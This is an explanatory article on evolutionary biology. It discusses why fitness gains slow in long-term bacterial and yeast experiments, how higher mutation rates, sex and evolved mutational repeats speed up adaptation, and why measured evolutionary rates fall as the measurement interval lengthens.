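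Those three changes all reduced the same problem. The engineered cells made too much of the foreign enzymes, which wasted resources and left many cells misshapen. Chou and colleagues modelled fitness as a benefit minus a burden. The ancestor's fitness of 1 was a benefit of 1.141 minus a burden of 0.141. A mutation that halves the burden raises fitness by about 0.07. A second that halves it again adds only about 0.035, and no number of such mutations can add more than 0.141. The fourth change acted mainly on the benefit, and its advantage did not shrink. This model explained 97% of the variation in fitness among the combined strains, compared with 64% for a model in which every mutation multiplies fitness independently.

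The amount of epistasis depends on the rule for combining mutations. Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, argue that it measures the mismatch between an experiment and an assumed model, and need not reflect any physical interaction. Suppose two mutations each add 0.5 to a fitness of 1, and together bring it to 2. If effects are assumed to add, there is no epistasis, but if they are assumed to multiply, the expected fitness is 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) and the same strains show diminishing returns. Chou and colleagues' model supports this point, because its mutations combine simply within the benefit and within the cost, and appear to interact only in total fitness. The slowdown is still real, because selection acts on proportional differences in growth, and a mutation spreads more slowly when its proportional advantage shrinks.

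### A changing supply of improvements

Both experiments used mutations that had already succeeded together in one lineage, so they were unlikely to include mutations that work badly together. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, tested a much wider range of mutations. They inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of Lenski's bacteria, hitting more than 78% of genes. Such an insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. They then grew the mutants together under the conditions of the original experiment and used DNA sequencing to track which became more common.

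The results for one population show how the share of beneficial insertions fell:

| Strain | Approximate fitness gain so far | Beneficial insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0% | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| Generation 2,000 | 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| Generation 15,000 | 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

A second population gave similar results. The supply of improvements therefore shrank quickly, even though the bacteria remained about as vulnerable to harmful changes as before.

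The set of beneficial insertions also changed. Only 5.9% of the insertions that helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000. Most had become neutral, and 17.2% had become harmful. Insertions that helped at both points made up about 0.4% of all insertions (5.9% of 6.8%), while 4.3% of all insertions were beneficial at generation 2,000. Roughly nine tenths of the insertions that were beneficial at generation 2,000 therefore hadn't helped the ancestor.

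Couce and colleagues attribute much of this turnover to redundancy. Many insertions that helped the ancestor fell in groups of neighbouring genes that work on the same process. Once one mutation has adjusted that process, the others no longer help. The new genetic background also makes other mutations useful, which helps explain how the population could keep improving for tens of thousands of generations.

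Mutations that arise often were also more likely to spread than those that help most. Across the twelve populations, the number of times a gene's mutations became common correlated at 0.71 with the gene's size as a target for mutation, but at only 0.26 with the mutations' measured benefit to the ancestor. This fits strong clonal interference, in which a very beneficial mutation that arises late may lose to a less beneficial one that arose earlier.

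The survey used insertions, which mostly disable genes, so it largely misses improvements that require a subtle change to a gene that keeps working. Mutations that presumably disable a gene made up more than half of the adaptive mutations early in the experiment but only about a quarter later. The total supply of beneficial mutations may therefore have fallen less than the survey measured.

In deriving the power law, Wiser and colleagues assumed that beneficial effects follow an exponential distribution. In the survey, they did at generations 2,000 and 15,000, but not in the ancestor. The model also attributes the whole slowdown to smaller benefits and keeps the rate of beneficial mutations constant, but Couce and colleagues found that beneficial insertions also became rarer.

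### Many explanations for one curve

Quite different processes can produce the same fitness curve. Good and Desai showed this by simulating competing models and comparing them with measurements through 50,000 generations from six populations that had kept their low mutation rate. In one model, which had no epistasis, the bacteria had a finite stock of possible improvements, each with a fixed benefit, and selection used them up. With a suitable mix of large and small benefits, this model matched the fitness curve as well as the diminishing-returns model did.

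Mutation counts can help distinguish the models, because the same fitness gain can come from a few large steps or many small ones. By generation 40,000, a typical bacterium carried about 60 mutations. Good and Desai estimate that fewer than 30 of these were neutral mutations that accumulated by chance, which leaves more than 30 beneficial ones. About half of the 60 mutations arose after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising slowly.

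| Model | Why gains slow | Fit to fitness curve | Fit to mutation counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stock, no epistasis | Improvements run out | Good | Poor |
| Random landscape | Better genotypes become rarer | Good | Poor |
| Diminishing returns (Wiser and colleagues) | Benefits shrink | Good | Plausible only after a change to the model |
| Two phases | Fast start, then a constant supply | Good after generation 10,000 | Good after generation 10,000 |

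In the random-landscape model, the fitness of each combination of mutations is unrelated to that of any other. When the simplest form of this model is set to match the fitness curve, it predicts only six or seven beneficial mutations by generation 40,000, far too few. The original diminishing-returns model comes closer, but it requires an implausibly high rate of large beneficial mutations. Capping the size of the benefits makes the rate more realistic, though the model still predicts slightly too few mutations early on and too many later.

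In the two-phase model, returns diminish sharply for the first 10,000 generations and then stop diminishing. After that, fitness rises by about 0.2% and about 1.1 mutations accumulate every 1,000 generations. A steady pace fits the later data almost as well as a slowing curve does, and it is also compatible with the gains that Lenski and colleagues later measured between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The choice of model matters more for longer projections. Over the 100,000 generations after generation 50,000, a steady pace would add roughly 20% to fitness, whereas the original power law implies about 11%.

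Good and Desai describe their estimates as consistent with the data but not strongly supported, because few genomes had been sequenced and the fitness measurements were noisy. Even so, their result shows that we cannot conclude from the bacterial record that returns kept diminishing after the early phase.

Kim and colleagues offer a possible reason for two phases. They model an organism as a set of modules, such as separate metabolic functions, where each mutation affects only one module. At first, the module with the most beneficial mutations improves while clonal interference holds the others back. As that module approaches its optimum, its remaining mutations become less beneficial, until mutations in other modules are just as beneficial. From then on, the modules improve together, a state they call module-selection balance.

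If this is right, successful mutations should first cluster in a few genes and later spread across many. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,464 mutations from six of Lenski's populations. They measured the spread with an "effective number" of genes, which gives more weight to genes that mutated often and would be 55 if the mutations were spread evenly over 55 genes. The effective number rose from about 55 at the start to about 85 by generation 17,500 and then levelled off.

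The pattern fits the theory, but its link to the fitness curve is tentative. Fitness gains had already slowed sharply by generation 5,000, long before the effective number of genes levelled off. Kim and colleagues also counted mutations in overlapping windows of 10,000 generations, which makes the timing less precise.

### Yeast and digital organisms

The slowdown also occurs in organisms other than *E. coli*. *The rule of declining adaptability in microbial evolution experiments* compares five studies of yeast, bacteria and viruses, in which researchers let strains of different initial fitness evolve for hundreds of generations. Less fit strains generally improved faster. *Epistasis and evolution* reports that the benefit of a single mutation often falls linearly as the fitness of its carrier rises.

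The closest counterpart to Lenski's experiment used baker's yeast. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes 270 populations, divided equally among three combinations of growth medium and temperature. Each day the team diluted the cultures into fresh medium, which allowed eight or ten generations of growth. After about 10,000 generations, 205 populations remained, and the rest had been lost to contamination, evaporation or pipetting errors. The team measured fitness at eight time points and sequenced 90 of the populations at six.

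Most of the yeast populations improved quickly for a few hundred generations and then more slowly, while mutations kept accumulating at a steady rate. Both patterns resemble those in Lenski's *E. coli*. Some of his populations also evolved much higher mutation rates or separate lineages that coexisted for a long time, but none of the yeast populations did.

Some populations did not follow this pattern. In one environment, several populations of diploid yeast, whose cells carry two copies of each chromosome, improved slowly at first and then rapidly. A few other populations made a sudden large gain when a mutation repaired a broken gene for making adenine, one of the building blocks of DNA. The repair would presumably have helped any population with the broken gene, but most never acquired it. A population can therefore go thousands of generations without a large improvement if only a very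 specific mutation provides it. Averaging across populations can hide such jumps behind a smooth curve.

Fitness gains also slow in Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Wiser (2015) found that fitness followed the same kind of power law as in the bacteria, in both Avida's simplest and its most complex environments. This suggests that the shape of the curve depends more on the general structure of mutation and selection than on the details of *E. coli*.

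### Why waiting times lengthen near a peak

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape. Each location is a genotype, the height there is the genotype's fitness, and a single mutation leads to a neighbouring location. A peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve. Returns diminish strongly even on a smooth hill with one peak.

In the simplest version of Kim and colleagues' model, fitness near the peak falls with the square of the distance from it. A step from 10 units away to 9 reduces the shortfall from 100 to 81, a gain of 19, while a step from 2 units to 1 gains only 3. The number of available improvements also shrinks in proportion to the distance. If mutations spread one at a time, the next success therefore takes longer, because fewer beneficial mutations arise and each is less likely to spread through the whole population. The table shows the combined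 effect relative to a population 100 steps from the peak.

| Steps left to the peak | Wait for the next success | Fitness gained per step | Fitness gained per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A population 90% of the way to its fitness peak gains fitness a thousand times more slowly than it did at the start, so an observer could easily conclude that it had already reached the peak.

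Waiting times for beneficial mutations can also lengthen when their benefits do not shrink. In Good and Desai's random landscape, the typical benefit stays the same size, but beneficial mutations become about 2.7 times rarer each time fitness increases by that amount. Fitness then rises with the logarithm of time, slowing severely but without a ceiling.

Real landscapes can be rugged, because a mutation that helps in one genetic background may do harm in another. This is especially common within a single protein. Chou and colleagues compared their bacteria with earlier work on an *E. coli* enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. In that work, researchers had built every combination of five mutations that together confer resistance to the drug cefotaxime. The combinations had a single peak, but the same mutation often raised resistance in some versions of the enzyme and lowered it in others.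 Its effect did not shrink consistently as resistance increased. Diminishing returns are therefore better established for mutations in different genes than within one enzyme.

Ruggedness can also create local peaks. If two mutations are each harmful alone but beneficial together, a population may remain stuck until one cell acquires both at once, or until a lineage with one of them survives long enough to gain the other. On this view, evolution slows because populations get trapped on peaks that are not the highest.

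The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2019 that populations may not reach even a local peak in any feasible time. Kaznatcheev analyzed evolution using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. On some landscapes, the number of steps to the nearest peak grows exponentially with the number of sites that can mutate. If the number of steps doubled with each added site, a landscape of 50 sites would require about 10^15 steps.

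Even some landscapes with a single peak and no traps are like this. On these, there is always a short uphill path to the peak, with at most one step per site. But selection favours whichever available mutant is fitter now, so it can follow an enormously longer path. For some more rugged landscapes, Kaznatcheev extended the result to every possible evolutionary process, assuming a widely believed but unproved conjecture in complexity theory. Improvement could then continue for any practical length of time, even though the number of genotypes, and so the maximum fitness, is finite.

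Kaznatcheev also showed that on these hard landscapes the benefits of nearby mutations cannot fall off exponentially fast, and linked this to the power law in Lenski's bacteria. The match is suggestive, but Good and Desai's comparison showed that very different landscapes can produce nearly identical fitness curves. Direct evidence would require mapping how large numbers of mutations combine, which quickly becomes impossible as the number grows. Chou and colleagues needed 16 strains to test four mutations. Testing every combination of the roughly 60 mutations in one of Lenski's bacteria at generation 40,000 would take about 10^18 strains.

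## Experiments in which the search process itself improved

In most evolution experiments, the organisms improve while the process that produces new variants stays the same. In a few, that process also changed. Mutations became more frequent, occurred more often where they were useful, or could be combined through sex. These experiments are the closest that experimental biology comes to self-improvement, because a lineage that produces better variants can change how fast its descendants evolve. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability.

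### Bacteria that mutated a hundred times faster

One such change arose spontaneously in Lenski's bacteria. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had become "mutators", with about a hundred times the ancestor's rate of single-letter DNA changes. In each case, a mutation had disabled a gene that helps repair DNA or clear away molecules that damage it.

Such a defect can spread even though far more mutations are harmful than helpful. *Changing Mutation Rates*, a page on the website of Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), estimates that the defect lowers fitness by only about 1%. The ancestor produced about 0.0005 new point mutations per genome per generation, so even at a hundred times that rate, about 95% of offspring carry no new mutation. Selection keeps mutators rare but never removes them, because repair genes keep breaking in new cells.

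Suppose mutators make up 0.05% of the cells, and each is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over the population. Together they have about a 5% chance of producing it. If one does, its repair defect spreads too, because asexual bacteria inherit the whole genome as a unit. After 14 takeovers, the chance that at least one came from a mutator is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Mutators are then hard to displace, because even at 1% of the population they have an even chance of producing the next such mutation. The defect therefore spread by luck, attached to a mutation that was useful for other reasons, and selection never had to favour faster search itself.

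The mutators provide a natural test of how a faster supply of mutations affects fitness. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski pooled three populations that had become mutators between about generations 2,500 and 8,500, and compared them with the six that kept the ancestral mutation rate. The mutators had higher mean fitness at 28 of 31 time points between generations 5,000 and 50,000. The direction of the difference is clear, although these are not 31 independent tests because successive samples come from the same few populations.

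The fitness gap between the mutators and the other populations was small. Lenski and colleagues reported how much fitness varied among nine populations at generations 40,000 to 60,000, with and without the group's three mutators, two of which were also in the earlier comparison. Those figures imply that the mutators were about 7% fitter on average, if they varied among themselves about as much as the other six populations did. The gap could not have exceeded about 8%, even if the mutators were all equally fit. One unusually unfit population accounts for about one percentage point of the gap.

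Under the power law, a population needs twice as many generations to become 7% fitter, so at generation 40,000 the mutators were about as fit as the other populations should be at generation 80,000. A hundredfold increase in mutations had made the search about twice as fast.

### A faster clock on the same curve

Wiser and colleagues' model predicts this kind of result. In the formula *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, the mutation rate affects only the number that multiplies *t*, not the exponent, so a population with a higher mutation rate moves along the same curve faster. The model reproduced the mutators' higher fitness by raising only the mutation rate, without changing the strength of diminishing returns.

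The table shows what a faster clock would do if it ran from the start of the experiment.

| Clock speed | Fitness at generation 50,000 | Compared with the original clock | Generations needed to reach *w* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.07 | 13,600 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 2.62 | 1.55 | 270 |

If evolution ran ten times faster, it would reach any given fitness in a tenth of the time, but at any given late date fitness would be only about 10^0.095 = 1.24 times as high. The size of the benefit again depends on the measure. At generation 50,000, the tenfold speedup would make the ratio of evolved to ancestral cells after an idealised one-day contest nearly seven times as high.

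Clonal interference explains why a hundred times as many mutations did not make adaptation a hundred times faster. When many beneficial mutations are competing, extra ones help mainly by making the mutation that wins somewhat more beneficial.

A rough estimate of the improvement follows from one of the model's best fits, in which the beneficial mutations available to the ancestor have a mean advantage of 1/85, or about 1.2%. Drawing a hundred times as many mutations from an exponential distribution with that mean raises the largest advantage by about ln(100)/85, or 5.4 percentage points. If the winning mutation previously gave a 10% advantage, it now gives about 15.4%. Each step is then 1.54 times as large and spreads about 1.54 times as fast, so fitness rises about 2.4 times as quickly.

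If the clock speeds up by that factor at about generation 4,700, where Wiser and colleagues placed the change, the mutators should be about 8% fitter by generation 40,000. This agrees well with the gap inferred from the later measurements, but the check is not fully independent, because they chose the model's mutation rate partly to fit the mutators' fitness.

### Harmful mutations and falling mutation rates

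The 1% fitness loss matters little while beneficial mutations raise fitness by 5% or 10%. As those gains shrink, repairing the defect can become as valuable as any other improvement still available. In one of Lenski's populations, the mutation rate fell independently in two lineages by about half, which reduced the fitness loss from about 1% to 0.5%. Both lineages still produced about 50 times as many mutations as the ancestor, which may be why the rate fell in stages instead of returning to normal at once. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that most of the mutator lineages later evolved lower rates. It also cites evidence that mutators are quicker than normal bacteria to lose the ability to use other foods, a loss that fitness assays on glucose would not detect.

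So the faster search in these populations was most useful when large improvements were plentiful. It tended to use them up, and selection began to remove it when they became scarce.

Other experiments found no benefit from a higher mutation rate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* followed *E. coli* that began with a mutation rate 140 times normal. After 900 days, they had gained no more fitness than the controls, and their mutation rates had fallen towards normal. This early decline may partly explain why the results differ from those of Lenski's populations, where high mutation rates persisted for tens of thousands of generations.

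### Sex in yeast

Sex can speed up the search without producing more mutations. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring, reduces clonal interference and can separate a beneficial mutation from harmful ones in the same genome.

Sexual populations of baker's yeast adapted "close to twice as fast" as asexual ones in an experiment at Harvard University, Michael Desai reports in Harvard Magazine's *Why evolution favors sex* (2016). His group compared six sexual populations with twelve asexual ones for about 1,000 generations. Each population had an effective size of about 100,000 cells. The sexual populations mated every 90 generations, eleven times in all. Yeast normally reproduces by division and rarely mates in the laboratory, so the team gave the cells drug-resistance genes and used drugs to kill any that had not mated.

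Each sexual population consisted of two separate mating types, so it might have adapted faster just because it had two subpopulations. To check, the team periodically mixed pairs of asexual subpopulations without letting them mate. These adapted no faster than unmixed ones, which left recombination as the likely cause.

DNA sequencing showed that recombination had made selection better at separating beneficial mutations from harmful ones. In four asexual populations, 143 of the 183 detected mutations fixed (78%), compared with 27 of 167 (16%) in four sexual populations. The sexual populations gained more fitness with less than a fifth as many fixed mutations. In the asexual populations, clearly harmful mutations had spread along with beneficial ones in the same genome, but the team found no clearly harmful mutations that fixed in the sexual populations.

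Goddard points out several limits of the experiment in a commentary, *Sex accelerates adaptation*. The yeast had one copy of each chromosome, while most sexual species have two. The environment was simple, and the study mainly tracked changes to single DNA letters, leaving out many larger rearrangements. Harvard Gazette's *The why behind sex* (2026) describes a later experiment that extended the comparison to other conditions. Over nearly 1,000 generations in a favourable environment, fitness rose by 8% in sexual populations and 5.7% in asexual ones. In saltier, hotter, less acidic or phosphate-poor conditions, the sexual populations had an advantage of 2% to 5.6%.

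This kind of advantage matters more in larger populations, where more beneficial mutations compete. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* cites experiments in which *E. coli* engineered to have both constant recombination and raised mutation rates adapted faster than controls. But 1,000 generations of yeast are too few to show whether recombination changes the shape of the return curve or only speeds up movement along it, as a higher mutation rate does in the model.

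### Bacteria selected for their ability to evolve

The researchers imposed the yeast's mating schedule rather than letting it evolve. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) instead set up a contest that rewarded the ability to evolve. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms, one that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid, and one that makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour mutants of the other form, so a culture can switch back and forth by mutation.

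The team kept four sets of eight lineages. A single cell's descendants had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose. One such mutant then founded a new culture, which had three days to produce a mat-forming mutant. If a lineage missed a deadline, the team replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Selection therefore acted on cells within a culture and also on whole lineages, favoring those that more reliably produced the next form.

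Two sets of lineages evolved mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher across the genome, much like Lenski's mutators. A third died out when none of its lineages could make the switch. The remaining set lasted for 80 switches over 720 days, during which the team identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. It evolved a more precise solution, with mutations increasingly concentrated in one regulatory gene. Mutations in that gene caused 306 of the 520 switches between forms.

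The crucial change was in a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of this gene. An extra copy of the sequence disables the gene, and removing the copy restores it. Cells easily miscopy repeated sequences, so a lineage with one extra copy could switch back more readily. As such switches became common, the share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches rises from about 5% to about 35%.

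The search for these switches improved in several steps:

| Stage | Rate of the relevant mutations, compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|
| Before any extra copy, with the gene more active | about 3 times |
| One extra copy | about 450 times |
| Five extra copies | more than 10,000 times |

The first step came from earlier mutations that had raised the gene's activity thirtyfold, because DNA that a cell transcribes more often also mutates more often. Each of these mutations had spread because it produced the form that a culture needed at the time. The increase in evolvability was a side effect, which selection among lineages could then build on. This answers a common objection to evolved evolvability, that it requires a disadvantage now in exchange for a future benefit.

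There was also a feedback loop, since extra copies make further miscopying more likely, which can add more copies. Yet every lineage that expanded the repeat eventually went back to a single copy. Barnett and colleagues suspected that the cultures were so large, and the time allowed for each switch so long, that the lineages didn't need a very high mutation rate. They therefore started 32 new lineages from a strain with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing the extra copy failed the next one. The survivors had added three copies instead, and after ten switches the lineages had eight extra copies on average and as many as 16.

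Faster switching also left a lineage more time for other useful mutations to spread. During the six-day stage, 21% of switches that used the repeat came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of other switches. In one lineage, two of these mutations together raised fitness in the mat-forming state by about 40%.

These bacteria became much better at finding two forms that their ancestors had already found many times. Nothing suggests that the repeat would help them solve an unrelated problem, except by saving time. Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime contrived but argue that disease-causing bacteria face similar selection when they must repeatedly evade a host's immune system, and many such bacteria have comparable repeats.

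### Single steps and compounding ones

Improvements to the search compound only if each one helps find the next. The *Pseudomonas* experiment comes closest, because its mutation rate rose in several steps and each extra copy made the next more likely. But the gains were confined to one gene and one task, and the process stalled once switching was fast enough to meet the deadline, resuming only when the researchers made the deadline harder to meet. The other mutations that faster switching allowed mostly affected movement and responses to the environment, and there is no evidence that they improved the search further.

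Repeated changes in the mutation rate are also not enough to show that the search process improved. *Evolutionary Instability Of Genomic Mutation Rate (2017)*, a doctoral thesis, found that mutation rates in *E. coli* populations that were already mutators changed again as the populations adapted, some rising and others falling. All had gained fitness, but the thesis detected no relationship between a strain's mutation rate and its fitness.

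Proteins offer a milder example of improved evolvability, also limited to a single step. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein produced variants that folded more reliably. These variants could tolerate more mutations, so they evolved a new colour more quickly when the researchers began selecting for it.

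One obstacle to compounding is that selection usually acts on present fitness first, so a lineage with a better search process has to survive long enough to benefit from it. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mixed more than 300 strains of wild yeast and let them compete for up to about 720 generations. In the four environments they followed to the end, every strain that still made up at least 1% of a population came from the top 5% in initial fitness. New mutations sometimes decided which of these strains won, but no strain that started far behind caught up by evolving faster.

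Under the bacterial power law, once fitness is well above the ancestor's, each further 24% gain takes ten times as many effective generations as the last. To make every such gain in the same amount of time, the search would have to become ten times faster after each one. Lenski's mutators became about twice as fast, but only once, and most later lost part of the increase in mutation rate that had made this possible.

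## Rates of change in fossils and living populations, and their dependence on the time interval

The experiments described so far lasted a few decades at most. Fossils extend the record of evolution to hundreds of millions of years, but they preserve traits such as tooth length and body size, not fitness. The most consistent pattern in these data is that evolution appears slower the longer the interval over which biologists measure it. Most biologists who study this pattern reject the literal interpretation, that evolution is far faster today than it was in the past, but they disagree about what causes the pattern and how much they can learn from it.

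### Darwins and haldanes

J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin in 1949 as a unit of evolutionary rate. One darwin is a change in a trait by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, per million years:

rate in darwins = ln(later size ÷ earlier size) / millions of years.

The haldane, which the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich named in 1993, measures change in standard deviations per generation. The standard deviation describes how much individuals in a population differ from one another, and selection acts on those differences. Biologists usually take logarithms of the measurements first, so that the unit reflects proportional differences.

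Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, illustrates the haldane with human height. Suppose average height rises from 170.7 to 171.6 cm in one generation. The natural logarithm of height, which has a standard deviation of 0.05, rises by 0.005, so the rate is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1 haldanes. If a generation lasts 25 years, or 0.000025 million years, the same change is a rate of 0.005 / 0.000025 = 200 darwins. Gingerich does not claim that the recent increase in height is evolution, since better nutrition could explain it.

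Haldane found that horses evolved at about 40 millidarwins, or 4% per million years, over intervals of 5 to 14 million years. The change in human height, at 200 darwins, is 5,000 times as fast. But it could not continue for long, because after 10,000 years at that rate the average person would be 12.6 metres tall.

The same changes can rank differently in the two units. If an animal grows without changing shape, its mass increases with the cube of its length, so its rate in darwins is three times as high for mass as for length. The rate in haldanes is the same for both, because the standard deviation of log mass is also three times as large. Haldanes are therefore better for comparing different traits, but they require an estimate of generation length and enough specimens to measure variation.

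### Similar changes over very different times

Gingerich compiled more than 500 rates of evolution in 1983. *Macroevolution* (2013), a set of online biology notes, divides them into rates from selection experiments, colonizations of new habitats, changes since the last ice age, and older fossils. Theobald (1999), in *29+ Evidences for Macroevolution*, gives averages of 60,000 darwins for laboratory selection, 370 for historical colonizations, and 0.6 for the fossil record. The average laboratory rate was about 100,000 times the average fossil rate.

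The amounts of change behind these rates may have differed much less. A trait under selection grows 35% in five years at 60,000 darwins, and a trait changing at 0.6 darwins grows 82% in a million years. The first rate is far higher, even though the change is smaller, because the change took much less time.

Theobald uses the figures to argue that living populations evolve quickly enough to account for the changes in the fossil record. They evolve so much faster than necessary that the puzzle is why long-term change is so small. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* calls this the paradox of stasis, in which change can be fast over a few generations but does not seem to accumulate over longer periods.

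### What the slope of the line means

Biologists usually plot the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval. Suppose that the net change over an interval *I* is typically *aI*^*c*, where *a* and *c* are constants. The rate is the change divided by the interval, so

log(rate) = log(*a*) + (*c* − 1) log(*I*).

The slope of the line is *c* − 1, and it depends on how changes add up.

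If a trait changes steadily in one direction, twice as much time brings twice as much change. The rate is then the same over any interval, so *c* = 1 and the slope is 0.

In a random walk, each generation's change is equally likely to be an increase or a decrease, regardless of earlier changes. The variances of independent steps add, so *n* steps, each with standard deviation σ, have a total variance of *n*σ². The typical net change is the square root of this, σ√*n*, so *c* = 1/2 and the slope is −1/2.

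If a trait fluctuates around a fixed mean, two samples taken 100,000 generations apart differ by about as much as two taken 100 generations apart, so *c* = 0 and the slope is −1.

The table shows the apparent rate, in haldanes, when a trait typically changes by 0.2 standard deviations from one generation to the next.

| Interval (generations) | Steady trend | Random walk | Fluctuation around a fixed mean |
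|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 |

After 100 generations, the random walk has typically moved 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations from its starting point, an apparent rate of 2 / 100 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation. After a million generations it has typically moved 200 standard deviations, an apparent rate of 0.0002. The apparent rate falls a hundredfold even though the population keeps taking steps of the same size.

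An upward slope would require *c* to be greater than 1, meaning that change accelerates as the interval grows. *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) lists some processes that could produce one. In runaway sexual selection, for example, a female preference and the male ornament it favours reinforce each other. De Lisle and Svensson suspect that such feedback soon reaches an equilibrium, so it is unlikely to produce an upward slope over millions of years.

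### From selected mice to fossils

Gingerich tested these expectations on an experiment in which D. S. Falconer bred mice for 23 generations. Falconer bred six lines for large size, six for small size, and six without selection. In the large lines, body weight rose by an average of 0.111 standard deviations per generation. The average rate per generation was nearly identical when Gingerich compared mice two or three generations apart.

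Rates in individual generations varied widely around this trend, with a standard deviation of 0.385. When Gingerich doubled the interval, the standard deviation fell to 0.212. Independent steps would have reduced it only to 0.27, which means that much of the variation must have been temporary and reversed in the next generation. Because the log-log plot uses the size of each change and ignores its direction, these swings raise the apparent rate over short intervals even when selection is steady. The slopes were −0.24 for the large lines and −0.15 for the small ones, close to the slope of 0 that a steady trend would give. The unselected lines had a slope of −0.84, between the values for a random walk and for fluctuation around a fixed mean.

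Gingerich then fitted lines to larger collections of data and extended them back to an interval of one generation. The last column shows the resulting estimates, with a range where increases and decreases gave different values.

| Data | Slope | Estimated change in one generation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection experiments, laboratory and field | −0.64 | 0.24 |
| Short-term studies of living populations | −1.05 | 0.49 to 0.66 |
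| Michigan field mice over the past century | −1.20 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Fossils | −1.02 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

Gingerich concluded that populations conservatively change by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation, far more than fossil rates suggest at first sight.

The extrapolation to one generation is weak when the slope is close to −1. Suppose fossil samples typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations whether they are a thousand or a million generations apart. A line with a slope of −1 then gives 0.2 standard deviations at one generation, however much the trait really changed per generation. Sampling error could produce such a result even if the trait never evolved. The average of 20 specimens has a sampling error of about 0.22 standard deviations, so two samples of 20 from an unchanging population typically differ by about 0.32.

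The mouse experiment provides better evidence because Falconer measured every generation. It shows that strong selection can sustain a change of about 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations per generation for 23 generations, but it doesn't show that wild populations usually change that fast.

### A ratio plotted against its own denominator

A rate is change divided by time, so a plot of rate against time has time on both axes. De Lisle and Svensson argue that this makes a negative slope almost inevitable. On logarithmic scales, the slope of rate against time is the slope of change against time minus 1. If the amount of change does not depend on the interval, the slope of the rate is −1.

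They applied this to six published datasets, some of which measure the formation of new species or genera instead of changes in traits. Adding 1 to the slope for rates gives the slope for the amount of change over time.

| Data | Slope of rate | Slope of change |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | −1.02 | −0.02 |
| Sexually selected traits | −1.31 | −0.31 (not distinguishable from 0) |
| New genera in the fossil record | −0.24 | 0.76 |
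| New species, from 114 evolutionary trees | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| New species, from 434 orders | −1.04 | −0.04 (not distinguishable from 0) |
| Changes within a single generation | −0.83 | 0.17 (not distinguishable from 0) |

The last row calls for caution because its rates fall in much the same way as the time interval grows, even though changes within one generation cannot be evolution from one generation to the next. The data come mainly from fished populations, whose average body size can fall simply because people catch the largest fish.

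De Lisle and Svensson also report that differences in the spread of time intervals explain 99.5% of the differences between the six datasets in how rate and time vary together. That figure falls to 39% without the body-size data, and six datasets are few for such a test. The slopes still differ, and they show that new genera accumulated over time in the fossil record, while differences in vertebrate body size barely did when all the intervals were pooled.

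The algebra therefore explains why a slope near −1 appears when change is unrelated to time, but not why change is unrelated to time. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, makes this point. Many simple models, including the random walk, predict that differences grow with time. When measured differences do not grow, either the measurements are misleading or evolution is not following those models.

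### Measurement error and selective samples

Measurement error makes short-term rates too high. An error of 1% in average size adds 10,000 darwins to the apparent rate if two samples are a year apart, but only 0.01 darwins if they are a million years apart. Dating errors can also make rates appear to fall as the interval lengthens, for instance if researchers underestimate short intervals and overestimate long ones.

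The choice of cases can have a similar effect. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in 1984 that Gingerich's curve was a "psychological and mathematical artifact". As Harmon and colleagues explain his objection, palaeontologists connect two fossils as ancestor and descendant only if they look reasonably alike. Lineages that changed a great deal are therefore left out of the data, which lowers the measured rates over long intervals.

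Very small changes may also go unnoticed. Suppose researchers report only changes between 5% and a doubling in size. Such changes correspond to rates between 4,900 and 69,000 darwins over ten years, but only 0.005 to 0.07 darwins over ten million years. Any collection of changes selected this way would show a steep fall in rates as the time interval lengthened, regardless of how the organisms evolved.

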